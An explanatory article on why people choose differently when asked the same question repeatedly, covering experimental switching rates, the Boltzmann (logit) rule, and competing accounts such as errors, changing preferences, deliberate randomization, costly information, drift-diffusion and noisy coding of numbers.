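# Why people choose differently when asked the same thing: error, changing preferences or deliberate randomization

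## What random choice is and how it is described

Stochastic choice, or random choice, occurs when a person chooses differently when offered the same options again. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the early 1950s, mostly by asking volunteers to choose between small gambles for money and then repeating the questions later in the session. In standard theories of choice, each person has a fixed ranking of the options and would change an answer only when two options tie. Real answers vary far more than ties could explain. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters to anyone who treats choices as evidence of what people want, such as an economist judging whether a policy leaves people better off or an engineer building software that learns its users' preferences.

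### How often people switch

Most of the evidence comes from choices between two lotteries, each of which pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) reviews experiments from 1951 to 1998 and reports that people commonly changed their answers to 15 to 30 per cent of repeated questions. In one of those experiments, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden gave 92 people 40 such choices twice each, and 676 of the 3,680 second answers (18.4 per cent) differed from the first. People who flipped a coin every time would switch on half the questions.

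Newer experiments give similar figures. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had 155 people answer 47 lottery questions four times. Two answers from the same person to the same question agreed 80.7 per cent of the time. In their second experiment, 28 people answered 72 questions twelve times over three separate days, and two such answers agreed 76.0 per cent of the time.

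Published rates of inconsistent choice are not always comparable, because researchers count different things. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 103 people chose from each of 37 pairs of lotteries four times. A person's four answers to a pair were not all the same in 18.8 per cent of cases. Comparing those answers two at a time gives a lower switching rate, about 9 to 13 per cent, because four answers that split three to one disagree in only three of the six possible comparisons, and an even split disagrees in four. Counting people gives a much higher rate, since 100 of the 103 were inconsistent on at least one pair. The rates also depend on the pairs used, which in this experiment ranged from near ties to lopsided choices, and people switch less on lopsided ones.

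Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, points to four experiments in which people switched substantially between gambles within minutes, with no change in their wealth, the other risks they faced or anything else obviously relevant. When the repeats are days apart, a person might want a different gamble because they have become richer or taken on some other risk in the meantime. Learning from results does not explain the switching either, since it persists when the experimenter reveals no outcomes until the end.

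People may also switch answers to diversify. If the experimenter pays for every answer, someone who sees the same pair of lotteries twice may sensibly choose each one once, much as an investor holds shares in two companies instead of one. Experimenters remove this motive by paying for a single answer drawn at random, but people still switch, as Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) note in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. Suppose someone chooses each lottery once and one of the two answers will count. That person has a half chance of playing each lottery. For anyone who values a gamble by averaging the worth of its outcomes, this mixture is worth the average of the two lotteries, which is never more than the worth of choosing the better one twice. People who value gambles in some other way could gain from the mixture, and one family of explanations starts from that possibility.

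Spicer and colleagues also tested whether the order of the questions affected people's answers. A prize of £50 may look large after a run of £10 prizes and small after a run of £100 prizes, so shuffling the questions between rounds could make people switch. They repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different order, and found strong evidence that order made no difference. Answers agreed less often when the two rounds were further apart, which would fit a slow drift in mood or taste, and more often as people gained experience with the task.

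### Lotteries, utility and choice probabilities

A small example will carry the definitions. The set of options available in one choice is a menu. Let this menu hold two options:

- S pays €8 for certain.
- R pays €20 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing.

The expected value of R, its average payoff over many plays, is €10, but many people would still take S. Economists describe such people with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each amount of money according to how much the person values it. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If u(x) is the square root of x, S has utility √8, about 2.83, and R has expected utility ½ × √20, about 2.24, so this person prefers S. Someone whose utility equals the amount of money prefers R, because its expected utility is 10 and the utility of S is 8.

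The person with square-root utility is risk averse, which means preferring a sure payment to a lottery with the same expected value. To this person, R is worth no more than a certain €5. Risk aversion needs a different definition when choice is random, and Wilcox proposes one based on probabilities. When two lotteries have the same expected value and one is a more spread-out version of the other, the more risk-averse of two people is always more likely than the other person to pick the safer lottery.

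Some choices do not depend on attitudes to risk. Loomes and colleagues compare R with R+, a lottery that pays €20 or 5 cents, each with probability ½. Nobody who likes money has a reason to prefer R, because R+ pays the same if the coin lands one way and slightly more if it lands the other. This makes R a dominated option. One lottery dominates another (first-order stochastic dominance) if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of receiving that amount or more, and for some amount a higher chance. R+ has a higher expected utility than R for cautious and reckless people alike, though the difference is very small.

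Theorists describe random choice with probabilities instead of a single predicted answer. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) define a stochastic choice function as a rule that gives, for any menu of options, the probability of choosing each one. If the probability of option S is 0.8, the person would pick S in about 80 of 100 repetitions.

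If a person picks one option with probability p each time, and the two occasions are independent, the chance of two different answers (the switching rate) is 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.8 that is 32 per cent. If p is the same for every question, the typical switching rates of 15 to 30 per cent correspond to people who take their more frequent option roughly 92 to 82 per cent of the time. These rates are compatible with fairly firm leanings, but not with a fixed ranking that the person always follows.

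### One person or many

All of this concerns variation in one person's answers to the same question on different occasions. Choice data often also vary because people differ from one another. Echenique and Tserenjigmid list both as sources of randomness in choice data.

Suppose 100 people each choose once between S and R, and 70 choose S. Perhaps each person picks S with probability 0.7. Or perhaps 70 of them would always pick S and 30 would always pick R, so nobody's choice is random. Asking a fresh group of 100 would not distinguish these cases, because about 70 would choose S in either one. Asking the same people twice and recording each person's choices would distinguish them, because about 42 of the 100 would switch in the first case and none would in the second.

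The mathematics of random utility does not separate the two cases either. The theorist imagines drawing a "choice type" from a fixed distribution, and that type then chooses without any randomness. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) points out that the distribution may describe one individual's changing assessments, or unobserved differences between people when the data come from a new sample each time. An analyst who has only pooled data, with one choice from each of many people, can therefore estimate the distribution quite well without knowing whether any individual is inconsistent.

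### The Boltzmann rule

The most widely used formula for choice probabilities is the Boltzmann rule, which economists know as logit and machine-learning researchers as softmax. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × utility). For an option a in a menu A,

P(a from A) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ exp(β u(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b in A. With only two options, a and b, this reduces to

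P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [u(a) − u(b)])).

The utilities affect the choice probabilities only through their difference, and economists often call the size of this difference the strength of preference. The odds are even when the difference is zero, and the better option becomes nearly certain to be chosen as the difference grows large. The parameter β sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the difference. The table applies the formula to the two choices described above, using square-root utility. The difference is about 0.59 between S and R and about 0.11 between R+ and R.

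| β | Probability of S over R | Probability of R+ over R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 53% |
| 2 | 77% | 56% |
| 5 | 95% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 75% |

At β = 0 utility has no influence and the person picks at random. As β grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches one. The right-hand column shows an awkward result: even at β = 5, where the person almost always gets the choice between S and R "right", the rule has them taking the dominated lottery R more than a third of the time. The formula depends only on the size of the utility gap, so it treats an obvious improvement of 5 cents like any other close choice.

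Wilcox calls β the precision parameter and writes it as λ. On one reading, its inverse is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in a person's comparison of the two options. On the reading more common in applied economics, the chooser knows about the noise but the analyst does not see it. The same β can therefore describe a person who compares options imprecisely or an analyst who lacks information the chooser has. Theorists have also derived the rule from several other accounts of behaviour.

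The value of β means little unless the scale of the utilities is known. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a β of 2 in one experiment and 5 in another is not enough to conclude that the second group chose more carefully. Adding the same constant to every utility also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Where the randomness can enter

A choice probability describes behaviour without explaining it. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) sort the possible explanations by the stage at which chance affects the decision. A person selects a preference to act on, calculates what each option is worth according to that preference, and carries out the resulting decision. Any of these steps can vary from one occasion to the next.

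In the random preference model, choices vary because the person's preferences vary. The person randomly draws a whole preference ordering, or a parameter such as a degree of risk aversion, and follows it without error. In the example, someone might be in a cautious mood four times out of five, with square-root utility, and otherwise care only about the average payoff. That person picks S 80 per cent of the time. Each choice correctly follows the person's preferences at that moment, and the person would not choose R in either mood when R+ is on offer.

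If the variation lies in the calculation, the preference is fixed and the person misjudges how the options compare. The usual version is the Fechner model, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who studied how people judge physical magnitudes such as weight. The person attaches a true value to each option but perceives it with a random disturbance, and so picks S whenever

u(S) + ε(S) > u(R) + ε(R),

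where the ε terms are independent random errors. The inequality itself belongs to a broader class, additive random utility, and nothing in the algebra obliges anyone to read ε as a mistake. It could equally be a passing taste for one of the options. "Fechner model" is the name for the reading on which it is an error.

Variation at the last stage is called a tremble. The person has settled on S but then presses the wrong key, or stops paying attention and answers without regard to preference. Theorists usually give a tremble a small constant probability, whether the question is easy or hard.

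A fourth account, deliberate randomization, differs from the other three in that people vary their answers on purpose, because they prefer a mixture of the options to any single one. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues formalize this idea in *Deliberately Stochastic*. In their model, a person has a stable ranking of lotteries, including those created by answering at random, and randomizes to get the best one available. On this account, someone who picks S 80 per cent of the time may prefer an 80 per cent chance of S and a 20 per cent chance of R to getting either option for certain.

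Three other explanations fit the scheme less neatly. People may have incomplete preferences, meaning that they neither rank two options nor judge them equally good, so their preferences don't determine the choice. They may also explore, trying different options to learn something useful for later choices. In a contest, players may vary their moves because an opponent could exploit any pattern. In a lottery experiment without feedback, people have no results to learn from and no opponent, so evidence on exploration and unpredictability has to come from other tasks.

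## Why one formula fits several explanations

Suppose a person who is repeatedly offered x and y picks x 70 per cent of the time and y 30 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β[u(x) − u(y)]), so

β[u(x) − u(y)] = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

With β set to 1, the utility of x is 0.85 higher than that of y. An analyst can get this number by assuming that the person makes errors, has changing tastes, likes to randomize, or must spend effort to learn about the options. Each assumption explains differently why the person chose y 30 per cent of the time, but all four lead to the Boltzmann rule.

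### Independent random terms

The textbook derivation starts from additive random utility, in which the person picks the option with the highest total, V(a) = u(a) + ε(a). The random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Its formula gives the chance that a term is at most t:

P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−βt)).

The Boltzmann rule follows in three steps.

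1. Give each option a weight w(a) = exp(βu(a)). The chance that the option's total is at most v is then exp(−w(a) exp(−βv)).
2. Replace each total by T(a) = exp(−βV(a)). The highest total has the smallest T, so the person picks the option with the smallest T. The chance that T(a) exceeds t is exp(−w(a)t), which is also the chance that an alarm going off at random, at an average rate w(a), is still silent at time t.
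3. The choice is now a race between alarms. Let W be the sum of all the weights. The probability density for a's alarm to go off at time t, with every other alarm still silent, is w(a) exp(−Wt). Adding this up over all times gives w(a)/W, which is the Boltzmann rule.

None of these steps depends on what ε represents. If ε is an error, x is better for this person by 0.85 and they choose y by mistake 30 per cent of the time. If ε is a passing taste, they prefer y on those occasions and make no mistakes. In either case, at β = 1 each random term has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than the utility gap.

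The derivation depends on the Gumbel distribution. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay trace the result to unpublished work by Holman and Marley in the 1960s. They note that later proofs showed independent random terms added to utility give the Boltzmann rule only if they have this distribution, and that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the terms should have it. Normally distributed terms lead to a different formula, called probit, which gives very similar probabilities when there are two options. Random utility differs from the Boltzmann rule only when the terms have some other distribution or depend on one another, although *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an alternative without that condition.

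### A wish to mix

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a person who chooses the probabilities themselves. In the version that leads to the Boltzmann rule, the person picks the probabilities p(a) that maximize

Σ p(a)u(a) + H(p)/β, where H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

The first term is expected utility. H is the entropy of the mixture, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero when one option is certain and about 0.69 for an even split between two options, so this person gets a bonus for spreading their choices.

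At the best mixture, shifting a little probability from one option to another brings no gain. The benefit of adding probability to option a is u(a) − [ln p(a) + 1]/β, so this must be the same for every option. Therefore ln p(a) equals βu(a) plus a constant, which makes p(a) proportional to exp(βu(a)). Every option gets some probability, because the benefit of adding more grows without limit as p(a) approaches zero.

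With β = 1, u(y) = 0 and u(x) = 0.85 in the example, always choosing x is worth 0.85 to this person. An even split is worth 1.12, and the 70/30 split is worth 1.20, the most they can get. On this account, the y choices are deliberate, and "correcting" them would make the person worse off.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that such a bonus could come from people's uncertainty about their own tastes. In their model, each option has an unknown extra value, and a cautious person plans as if an opponent will set these extras to their disadvantage. The opponent faces a penalty for making the extras low, so it lowers them most for the options the person is most likely to choose. With the penalty that produces the Boltzmann rule, the extra for an option is −ln p(a)/β. When the person chooses x with probability 70% and y with probability 30%, the extras are 0.36 for x and 1.20 for y. Adding them to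 the options' known values brings both to 1.20, so the person has no reason to change these probabilities.

The same maximization can also describe someone who doesn't want to randomize. Fudenberg and colleagues mention that carrying out a decision accurately may take effort. Answering at random then takes no effort and answering with certainty takes the most, so the person accepts some mistakes to save effort. The entropy term now represents the effort of being accurate, and the y choices are errors again.

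### Costly information

In Matějka and McKay's model, people start out unsure what the options are worth and decide how much to find out. A commuter who knows how long the train takes but not how long the bus takes might check a timetable or ask a neighbour. Economists call this rational inattention, because the person ignores information that isn't worth the effort of getting.

Let v(a) be the actual payoff of option a. The person has prior beliefs about the payoffs, chooses what to learn, and then takes the option that looks best. Learning subtracts λ from the payoff for each unit by which it reduces the entropy of those beliefs. This assumption would be natural if the person learned by asking yes-or-no questions and each question reduced the payoff by the same amount.

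It is wasteful to pay for a distinction that makes no difference to the choice, so each possible finding can stand for a recommendation of one option. Let P(a given v) be the probability of choosing a when the payoffs are v, and let P₀(a) be its average over all the payoffs the person thought possible. The cost of information is then λ times the average of

Σ P(a given v) ln[P(a given v)/P₀(a)].

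The person maximizes expected payoff minus this cost. At the optimum, v(a) − λ ln[P(a given v)/P₀(a)] is the same for every option the person ever chooses, and rearranging gives

P(a given v) = P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ).

If the options look alike before the person investigates, the P₀ terms are equal and cancel, leaving the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, an option that looked promising in advance keeps an advantage unrelated to its actual payoff.

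In the 70/30 example, the inferred payoff gap depends on the person's prior beliefs. With λ = 1, the gap is 0.85, as before, if the options look alike in advance. It falls to ln(7/3) − ln(6/4), or about 0.44, if the person would choose x 60 per cent of the time on average across all the payoffs they thought possible. If that average is 70 per cent, x and y are worth the same, and the person favours x only because of their prior beliefs. An analyst who applied the plain Boltzmann rule would mistake the effect of those beliefs for a higher payoff.

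### Derivations that name no cause

In reward learning, software infers what a person wants from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify using the Boltzmann rule for this with a maximum-entropy argument. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount on average. They then select the highest-entropy pattern of choice with that average shortfall, on the grounds that any other would assume information the observer lacks. The result is the Boltzmann rule, with a lower β for a larger shortfall.

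In the example, the person loses 0.85 each time they choose y, or about 0.25 per choice on average. Because there are two options, an observer who knew only the utility gap and this average loss could work out the 70/30 split without the entropy principle. The principle is needed when there are three or more options, because the person could then lose 0.25 on average through many small lapses or a few large ones.

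The calculation closely resembles the one for a person who likes to mix, but here entropy measures what the observer does not know. Jeon and colleagues present it as a model of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. But their assumption covers only the average result, not its cause in the person, so it would fit someone who always settles for second best as well as someone who usually picks the best option and occasionally makes a mistake.

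The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 by assuming only that the ratio between the probabilities of two options is the same in every menu that contains both. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, describe this as a rule of conditional probability. If someone chooses x, y and z with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, removing z should raise the probability of x to 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, which is the probability that they would choose x from all three given that they don't choose z. Both someone who makes errors and someone who likes to randomize could follow this pattern.

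### Utility and β are not separately visible

The 70/30 split determines only the product of β and the utility gap between x and y, which is 0.85. The gap could be 0.17 with β = 5, or 8.5 with β = 0.1. Even the sign of the gap depends on assuming that β is positive. With β = −1, the same formula describes a person who prefers y but tends to choose x.

The same problem arises in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026), which models people deciding whether to take up a treatment, such as a training course. Each person perceives the treatment's net benefit, M, with an error of size σ, and the probability that they take up the treatment depends only on the ratio M/σ. A 70 per cent probability could therefore come from a large benefit perceived with a large error or a small benefit perceived with a small error.

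β measures something different under each explanation. It is higher when the random terms are smaller, when the person has less taste for mixing, or when information is easier to get. If one person splits 70/30 and another 95/5, the second might be more careful, less fond of variety or better informed, or might care more about the difference between the options. Raising the stakes does not separate these possibilities either, because doubling the utility gap moves the 70/30 person to about 84/16 under every account in which β stays fixed.

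### What choice frequencies can rule out

Choices from menus of different sizes can rule out some explanations. The simplest test is regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one already there. The Boltzmann rule satisfies regularity because a new option increases the denominator of the formula without changing the numerator. Every random utility model whose random terms do not depend on the menu also satisfies it, because if x has the highest utility among x, y and z on a given occasion, it also has the higher utility between x and y.

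A stricter test uses quantities named after Henry Block and Jacob Marschak. Under random utility, the person has some ranking of all the options on each occasion. For an option a in a menu F, consider the chance that a ranks above everything else in F and below everything outside it. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) gives the formula for calculating it from choice probabilities:

q(a, F) = Σ (−1)^|B∖F| P(a from B),

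where the sum runs over every menu B that contains F, and |B∖F| is the number of options in B but not in F. With three options, q(x, {x, y}) is P(x from {x, y}) − P(x from {x, y, z}), the chance that z ranks above x and x above y. A probability cannot be negative, so a negative value rules out random utility. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978: if none of these quantities is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces the data exactly. The full test needs choices from every menu, which for five options means 26 menus with at least two options each.

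Regularity guarantees that a random utility model fits when there are three options, but not when there are four. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a person who gets a different bonus for mixing, based on the sum of ln p(a). This person's choices satisfy regularity but violate the Block–Marschak conditions. One of the quantities that must be non-negative under those conditions is 0.191 + 0.161 − 0.177 − 0.177, or about −0.002. Detecting a violation this small would take more than half a million choices from each of the four menus involved, even at the modest standard of two standard errors.

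Other explanations can break regularity itself. In the model of deliberate randomization by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, random choice always comes with violations of regularity. Some options complement each other, so a new option can make an old one more attractive as part of a mixture. A violation can also come from costly information. Matějka and McKay give an example with two possible situations:

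| Option | Payoff in situation 1 | Payoff in situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | ½ | ½ |
| C | Y | −Y |

Suppose situation 1 is much more likely. With only A and B available, the person takes B without investigating. If Y is large, adding C makes it worth finding out which situation holds. Someone who learns that it is situation 2 may well choose A, so adding C raises the probability of choosing A from zero.

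A violation of regularity rules out every ordinary random utility model. We learn much less when data pass the tests, because data that follow the Boltzmann rule pass all of them, whether they come from errors, changing tastes or deliberate randomization.

The data could even come from people who don't maximize any preference. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, imagine diners who choose among chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half rank chicken first and steak second, and the other half rank steak first and chicken second. In a second group, half the diners choose chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody in either group chooses frogs' legs when another dish is available. No fixed ranking fits any diner in the second group, yet both groups choose each dish in the same proportions from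 every menu.

A group made up entirely of inconsistent diners could produce the same data only because the original diners were evenly split. If 51 per cent of them had preferred chicken and 49 per cent steak, at least 2 per cent of any group producing the same data would have to be consistent chicken lovers. But Caliari and Petri prove that whenever every option has some chance of being chosen, as under the Boltzmann rule, the data could have come from a group in which at least some choosers are irrational in this sense.

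### Tests on which the explanations differ

Other kinds of evidence can separate explanations that predict the same frequencies. One test is to offer people a choice between a lottery and another that dominates it, as with R and R+ earlier. If each lottery gets its own random term, people often choose the dominated one. If only their utility function varies and they always like more money, they never do. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call this second model random expected utility.

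Asking a question several times in a row tests how long the source of randomness lasts. An error might be fresh each time or come from a misreading that persists. A taste might change within seconds or last all day. De Paula and Tamer point out that repeated choices can rule out non-random behaviour only if the researcher restricts how behaviour may change over time, since a preference that shifts along a predetermined path could produce any sequence of answers. Deliberate randomizers might not switch either. If one answer counts for payment, a person who wants a 70/30 mixture could split their answers, or make one mental draw and repeat the result every time.

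Offering a coin flip for a small fee tests whether people value the mixture itself. The person in the entropy example would gain 0.27 by switching from getting x for certain to a fair coin flip. But they would gain more by mixing 70/30 themselves for free, so they have a reason to pay for the flip only if mixing unaided is difficult or impossible.

The formulas above do not include time, so predicting response times requires a further assumption about how a decision unfolds. In the table, "entropy version" means the model that leads to the Boltzmann rule. An asterisk marks predictions that depend on how long a random term, a taste, a finding or a mental draw lasts.

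| Test | Errors in comparing options | Changing preferences | Deliberate randomization | Costly information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated option | Often chosen if the utility gap is small | Never chosen if every preference favours more money | Never chosen if the ranking of mixtures respects dominance; sometimes chosen in the entropy version | Never chosen if the dominance is obvious in advance |
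| In-a-row repeats | Switching, if each error is fresh* | Little switching, if a taste outlasts the series* | Switching, if the person mixes by splitting answers* | Little switching, if the person keeps what they learned* |
| Added option | Never raises the probability of an existing one | Never raises it | Can raise it if options complement each other; never in the entropy version | Can raise it by making investigation worthwhile |
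| Paying for a coin flip | No, except by mistake | No | Yes, if the fee is small and mixing unaided is hard | No, because the coin gives no information about the options |
| Response times | Slower near ties, if the person gathers noisy evidence until one option is ahead | No prediction without an added account of timing | No prediction without an added account of timing | Slower when there is more worth learning, if learning takes time |

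## Errors in judging and comparing options

Under the Fechner model, a person choosing between x and y picks the worse option whenever their error in comparing them reverses the sign of the true utility gap, u(x) − u(y). Mistakes are therefore most common when the gap is small. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the person picks the better option 69 per cent of the time when the gap is half of σ, 84 per cent when it equals σ, and 98 per cent when it is twice σ.

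These mistakes are frequent only when the gap between the options is small. The average loss per choice, which is the gap multiplied by the chance of a mistake, is about 0.15σ, 0.16σ and 0.05σ in the three cases, and it never exceeds about 0.17σ, however large the gap.

### Closer values, more mistakes and slower answers

Psychologists first found this pattern in tasks with right answers, such as judging which of two sounds is louder. People make more mistakes and take longer to answer as the sounds become more alike. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) notes that both effects also appear when the answer is a matter of taste, as in Dashiell's 1937 work on favourite colours.

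In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same bets repeatedly and looked for bets that each person accepted about half the time. They assumed the person was indifferent between accepting and declining those bets, calculated some utilities from them, and estimated the rest by drawing straight lines between the calculated values. People did not always choose the option with the higher utility, but they chose it more often as the difference in utility grew.

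Evidence like this can be circular. Suppose an analyst fits the Boltzmann rule to someone's choices and then plots the same choices against the estimated utility gaps. The plot will tend to show more consistent choices at larger gaps even if the person flipped a coin every time, because the analyst picked the utilities that make the choices look most orderly. A fairer test estimates utilities from some choices and checks the pattern on others. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, ran this test and report that new choices still take longer, and contradict the estimated preferences more often, when the expected utilities are close. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *The gradual nature of economic errors*, used tasks in which the best choice did not depend on attitudes to risk. Mistakes and response times again rose gradually as the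 options' expected values came closer.

Researchers can estimate people's preferences from their response times, without using their choices. Christopher Chabris and colleagues asked people to choose between money now and money later, and estimated how heavily each person discounted the delay. People should hesitate longest when the two offers are worth nearly the same to them, so the researchers could make the estimate from response times alone. The results were nearly identical to estimates from the choices.

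People spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them because they don't know in advance that the options are nearly equal, and a small difference takes longer to detect than a large one.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, represents this idea as a process in which a person choosing between x and y gathers evidence a little at a time, perhaps by recalling past experiences with each. The running total of this evidence, Z, favours x when it is positive and y when it is negative.

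1. Z starts at zero, so the person has no initial leaning.
2. In each short interval of length τ, Z moves by dτ on average. The drift d is positive if x is better and negative if y is better.
3. Random noise with variance s²τ adds to each movement, because a particular memory or thought may favour the worse option.
4. The person stops as soon as Z reaches one of two thresholds. They choose x if it reaches b and y if it reaches −b.

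To find the probability of choosing x, consider the quantity exp(−θZ) for some number θ. Each interval multiplies it by a random factor whose average is exp(−θdτ + θ²s²τ/2). This average equals 1 if θ = 2d/s², so with that θ the quantity keeps its starting value of 1 on average. When the person stops, it is exp(−k) at the upper threshold and exp(k) at the lower one, where k = 2bd/s². If P is the probability of stopping at the upper threshold, then

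P exp(−k) + (1 − P) exp(k) = 1,

and solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bd/s²)).

If the drift is proportional to the utility gap, so that d = c[u(x) − u(y)], this is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2bc/s². Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer point out that researchers require the drift to favour the better option but have no agreed formula for turning utility gaps into drift. If drift grows more slowly than the gap, for instance, choices are still noisy but no longer follow the Boltzmann rule.

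The threshold b measures caution. A person with a higher threshold demands more evidence before deciding, and so takes longer on average. On average, Z rises by d per unit of time and ends at bP − b(1 − P), so the average decision time is b(2P − 1)/d. The table shows the effect of doubling either the threshold or the drift for someone who initially chooses x 70 per cent of the time, with s² = 1 throughout.

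| Case | Threshold b | Drift d | Chooses x | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.42 | 70% | 0.94 |
| More cautious | 2 | 0.42 | 84% | 3.26 |
| Stronger preference | 1 | 0.85 | 84% | 0.81 |

Both changes raise the share of x choices to about 84 per cent. An analyst who sees only the choices and holds β at 1 would conclude in both cases that the utility gap had doubled from 0.85 to 1.69. But in the middle row, the person's values have not changed and they are only taking more care. The analyst could distinguish the two cases by their decision times, because the cautious person takes more than three times as long as before, while the person with the stronger preference decides slightly faster.

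With fixed thresholds, mistakes take as long as correct choices on average. But if a person has gathered evidence for a long time and the total is still near zero, the options are probably close in value and further thought is hardly worth the time. The best strategy is therefore to lower the thresholds as time passes. Late decisions then rest on weaker evidence, so mistakes tend to be slower than correct choices.

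### Noisy coding of numbers

The noise may also enter before the person compares the options, when they take in the amounts. People who estimate the number of dots in a picture without counting make errors roughly proportional to that number. This would happen if the brain recorded quantities on a logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise at every point. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) argue that people often judge written sums of money in the same approximate way, even when they can repeat the exact figures.

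In their model, the person wants only to maximize their average winnings. They choose between a sure amount C and a probability p of winning X. Their impressions of X and C are ln X and ln C plus independent normal errors with standard deviation ν. They also know from experience how large such amounts tend to be, with ln X and ln C each varying around a common mean with standard deviation σ. An unusually large impression is probably an overestimate, so the best guess lies between the impression and the typical amount. On the logarithmic scale, the impression gets a weight of

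w = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

The person takes the lottery if p times their best guess of X exceeds their best guess of C. This happens when the impression of X exceeds that of C by more than ln(1/p)/w. The probability of taking the lottery is therefore

Φ([ln(X/C) − ln(1/p)/w] / (√2 ν)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

In the earlier choice between a sure €8 (S) and an even chance of €20 (R), the prize is 2.5 times the sure amount. If w is two-thirds, it typically seems only 2.5^(2/3), or about 1.84, times as large after the person allows for noise. An even chance is worth taking only if the prize seems at least twice the sure amount, so the person usually takes S, and with ν = 0.25 they choose R 36 per cent of the time. Someone who calculated exactly would always choose R, which is worth €10 on average. An observer would call this person risk averse, although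 they care only about average winnings and make the best use of imprecise impressions.

The formula depends on the ratio of X to C, so the person is just as reluctant to give up 80 cents for an even chance of €2. This is hard to explain with ordinary expected utility theory. If people value their total wealth along a smooth curve, the curve is almost straight over the small range of a €2 gamble, so they should be almost indifferent to the risk.

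In the Fechner model, risk aversion comes from the utilities and inconsistency from the error, so they are separate traits. Under noisy coding, the same imprecision causes both, so people who choose more randomly should also look more risk averse. Khaw and colleagues found this in an experiment, and Garcia and others replicated it. Garcia and others also linked both traits to a separate measure of how precisely each person perceived numbers. Other researchers have made people look more risk averse by giving them a second mental task to do while choosing.

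If noisy coding is the cause, a person's most frequent answer may not be the one that serves them best. In the example, they choose S 64 per cent of the time even though R would earn them more.

Khaw and colleagues do not apply the model to every choice. Someone choosing between $20 and $22 for certain can compare the numerals exactly and will always take the $22. Noisy coding of payoffs also leaves some questions about risk open. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk*, Woodford (2025) calls it even more puzzling that the same people avoid risk in some kinds of gamble and seek it in others.

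### When the utility gap does not predict the noise

The basic Fechner model has the same error distribution for every pair of options, which is not always realistic. The lottery R+ from the earlier example is only slightly better than R, but anyone can see that it is better. Two health insurance plans with different prices, doctors and benefits may be hard to compare even if one is worth much more. A more flexible model divides the utility gap by a measure of how difficult the comparison is:

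P(x over y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / D(x, y)),

where F is an increasing function and D is larger for harder comparisons. Mistakes can then be both frequent and expensive.

One way to detect such differences is to look at three options. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. The gap between A and C is larger than either of the others, so if only gaps matter, they should choose A over C more consistently than A over B or B over C. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks that fails this test:

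- Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time.
- They chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent of the time.
- They chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 per cent of the time, when the figure should have been at least 84.

Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, but these percentages pool many people's choices. Si shows that the same figures could come from people who find every comparison easy and never choose randomly, but who disagree about fruit. In Si's example, 58 per cent rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 3 per cent rank KitKat first and M&M's last, and the other 39 per cent rank Fruit Snacks first, with 23 per cent putting KitKat second and 16 per cent putting M&M's second.

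Disagreement between people cannot explain every pattern of choices. Suppose 90 per cent choose A over B, 90 per cent choose B over C, and only 60 per cent choose A over C. If nobody chose randomly, at least 80 per cent would have to rank A over B and B over C, and so A over C. Si proves that the 60 per cent figure is impossible even if people do choose randomly, as long as each person's choice probabilities depend only on utility differences. To produce that figure, some comparisons would have to be harder than others.

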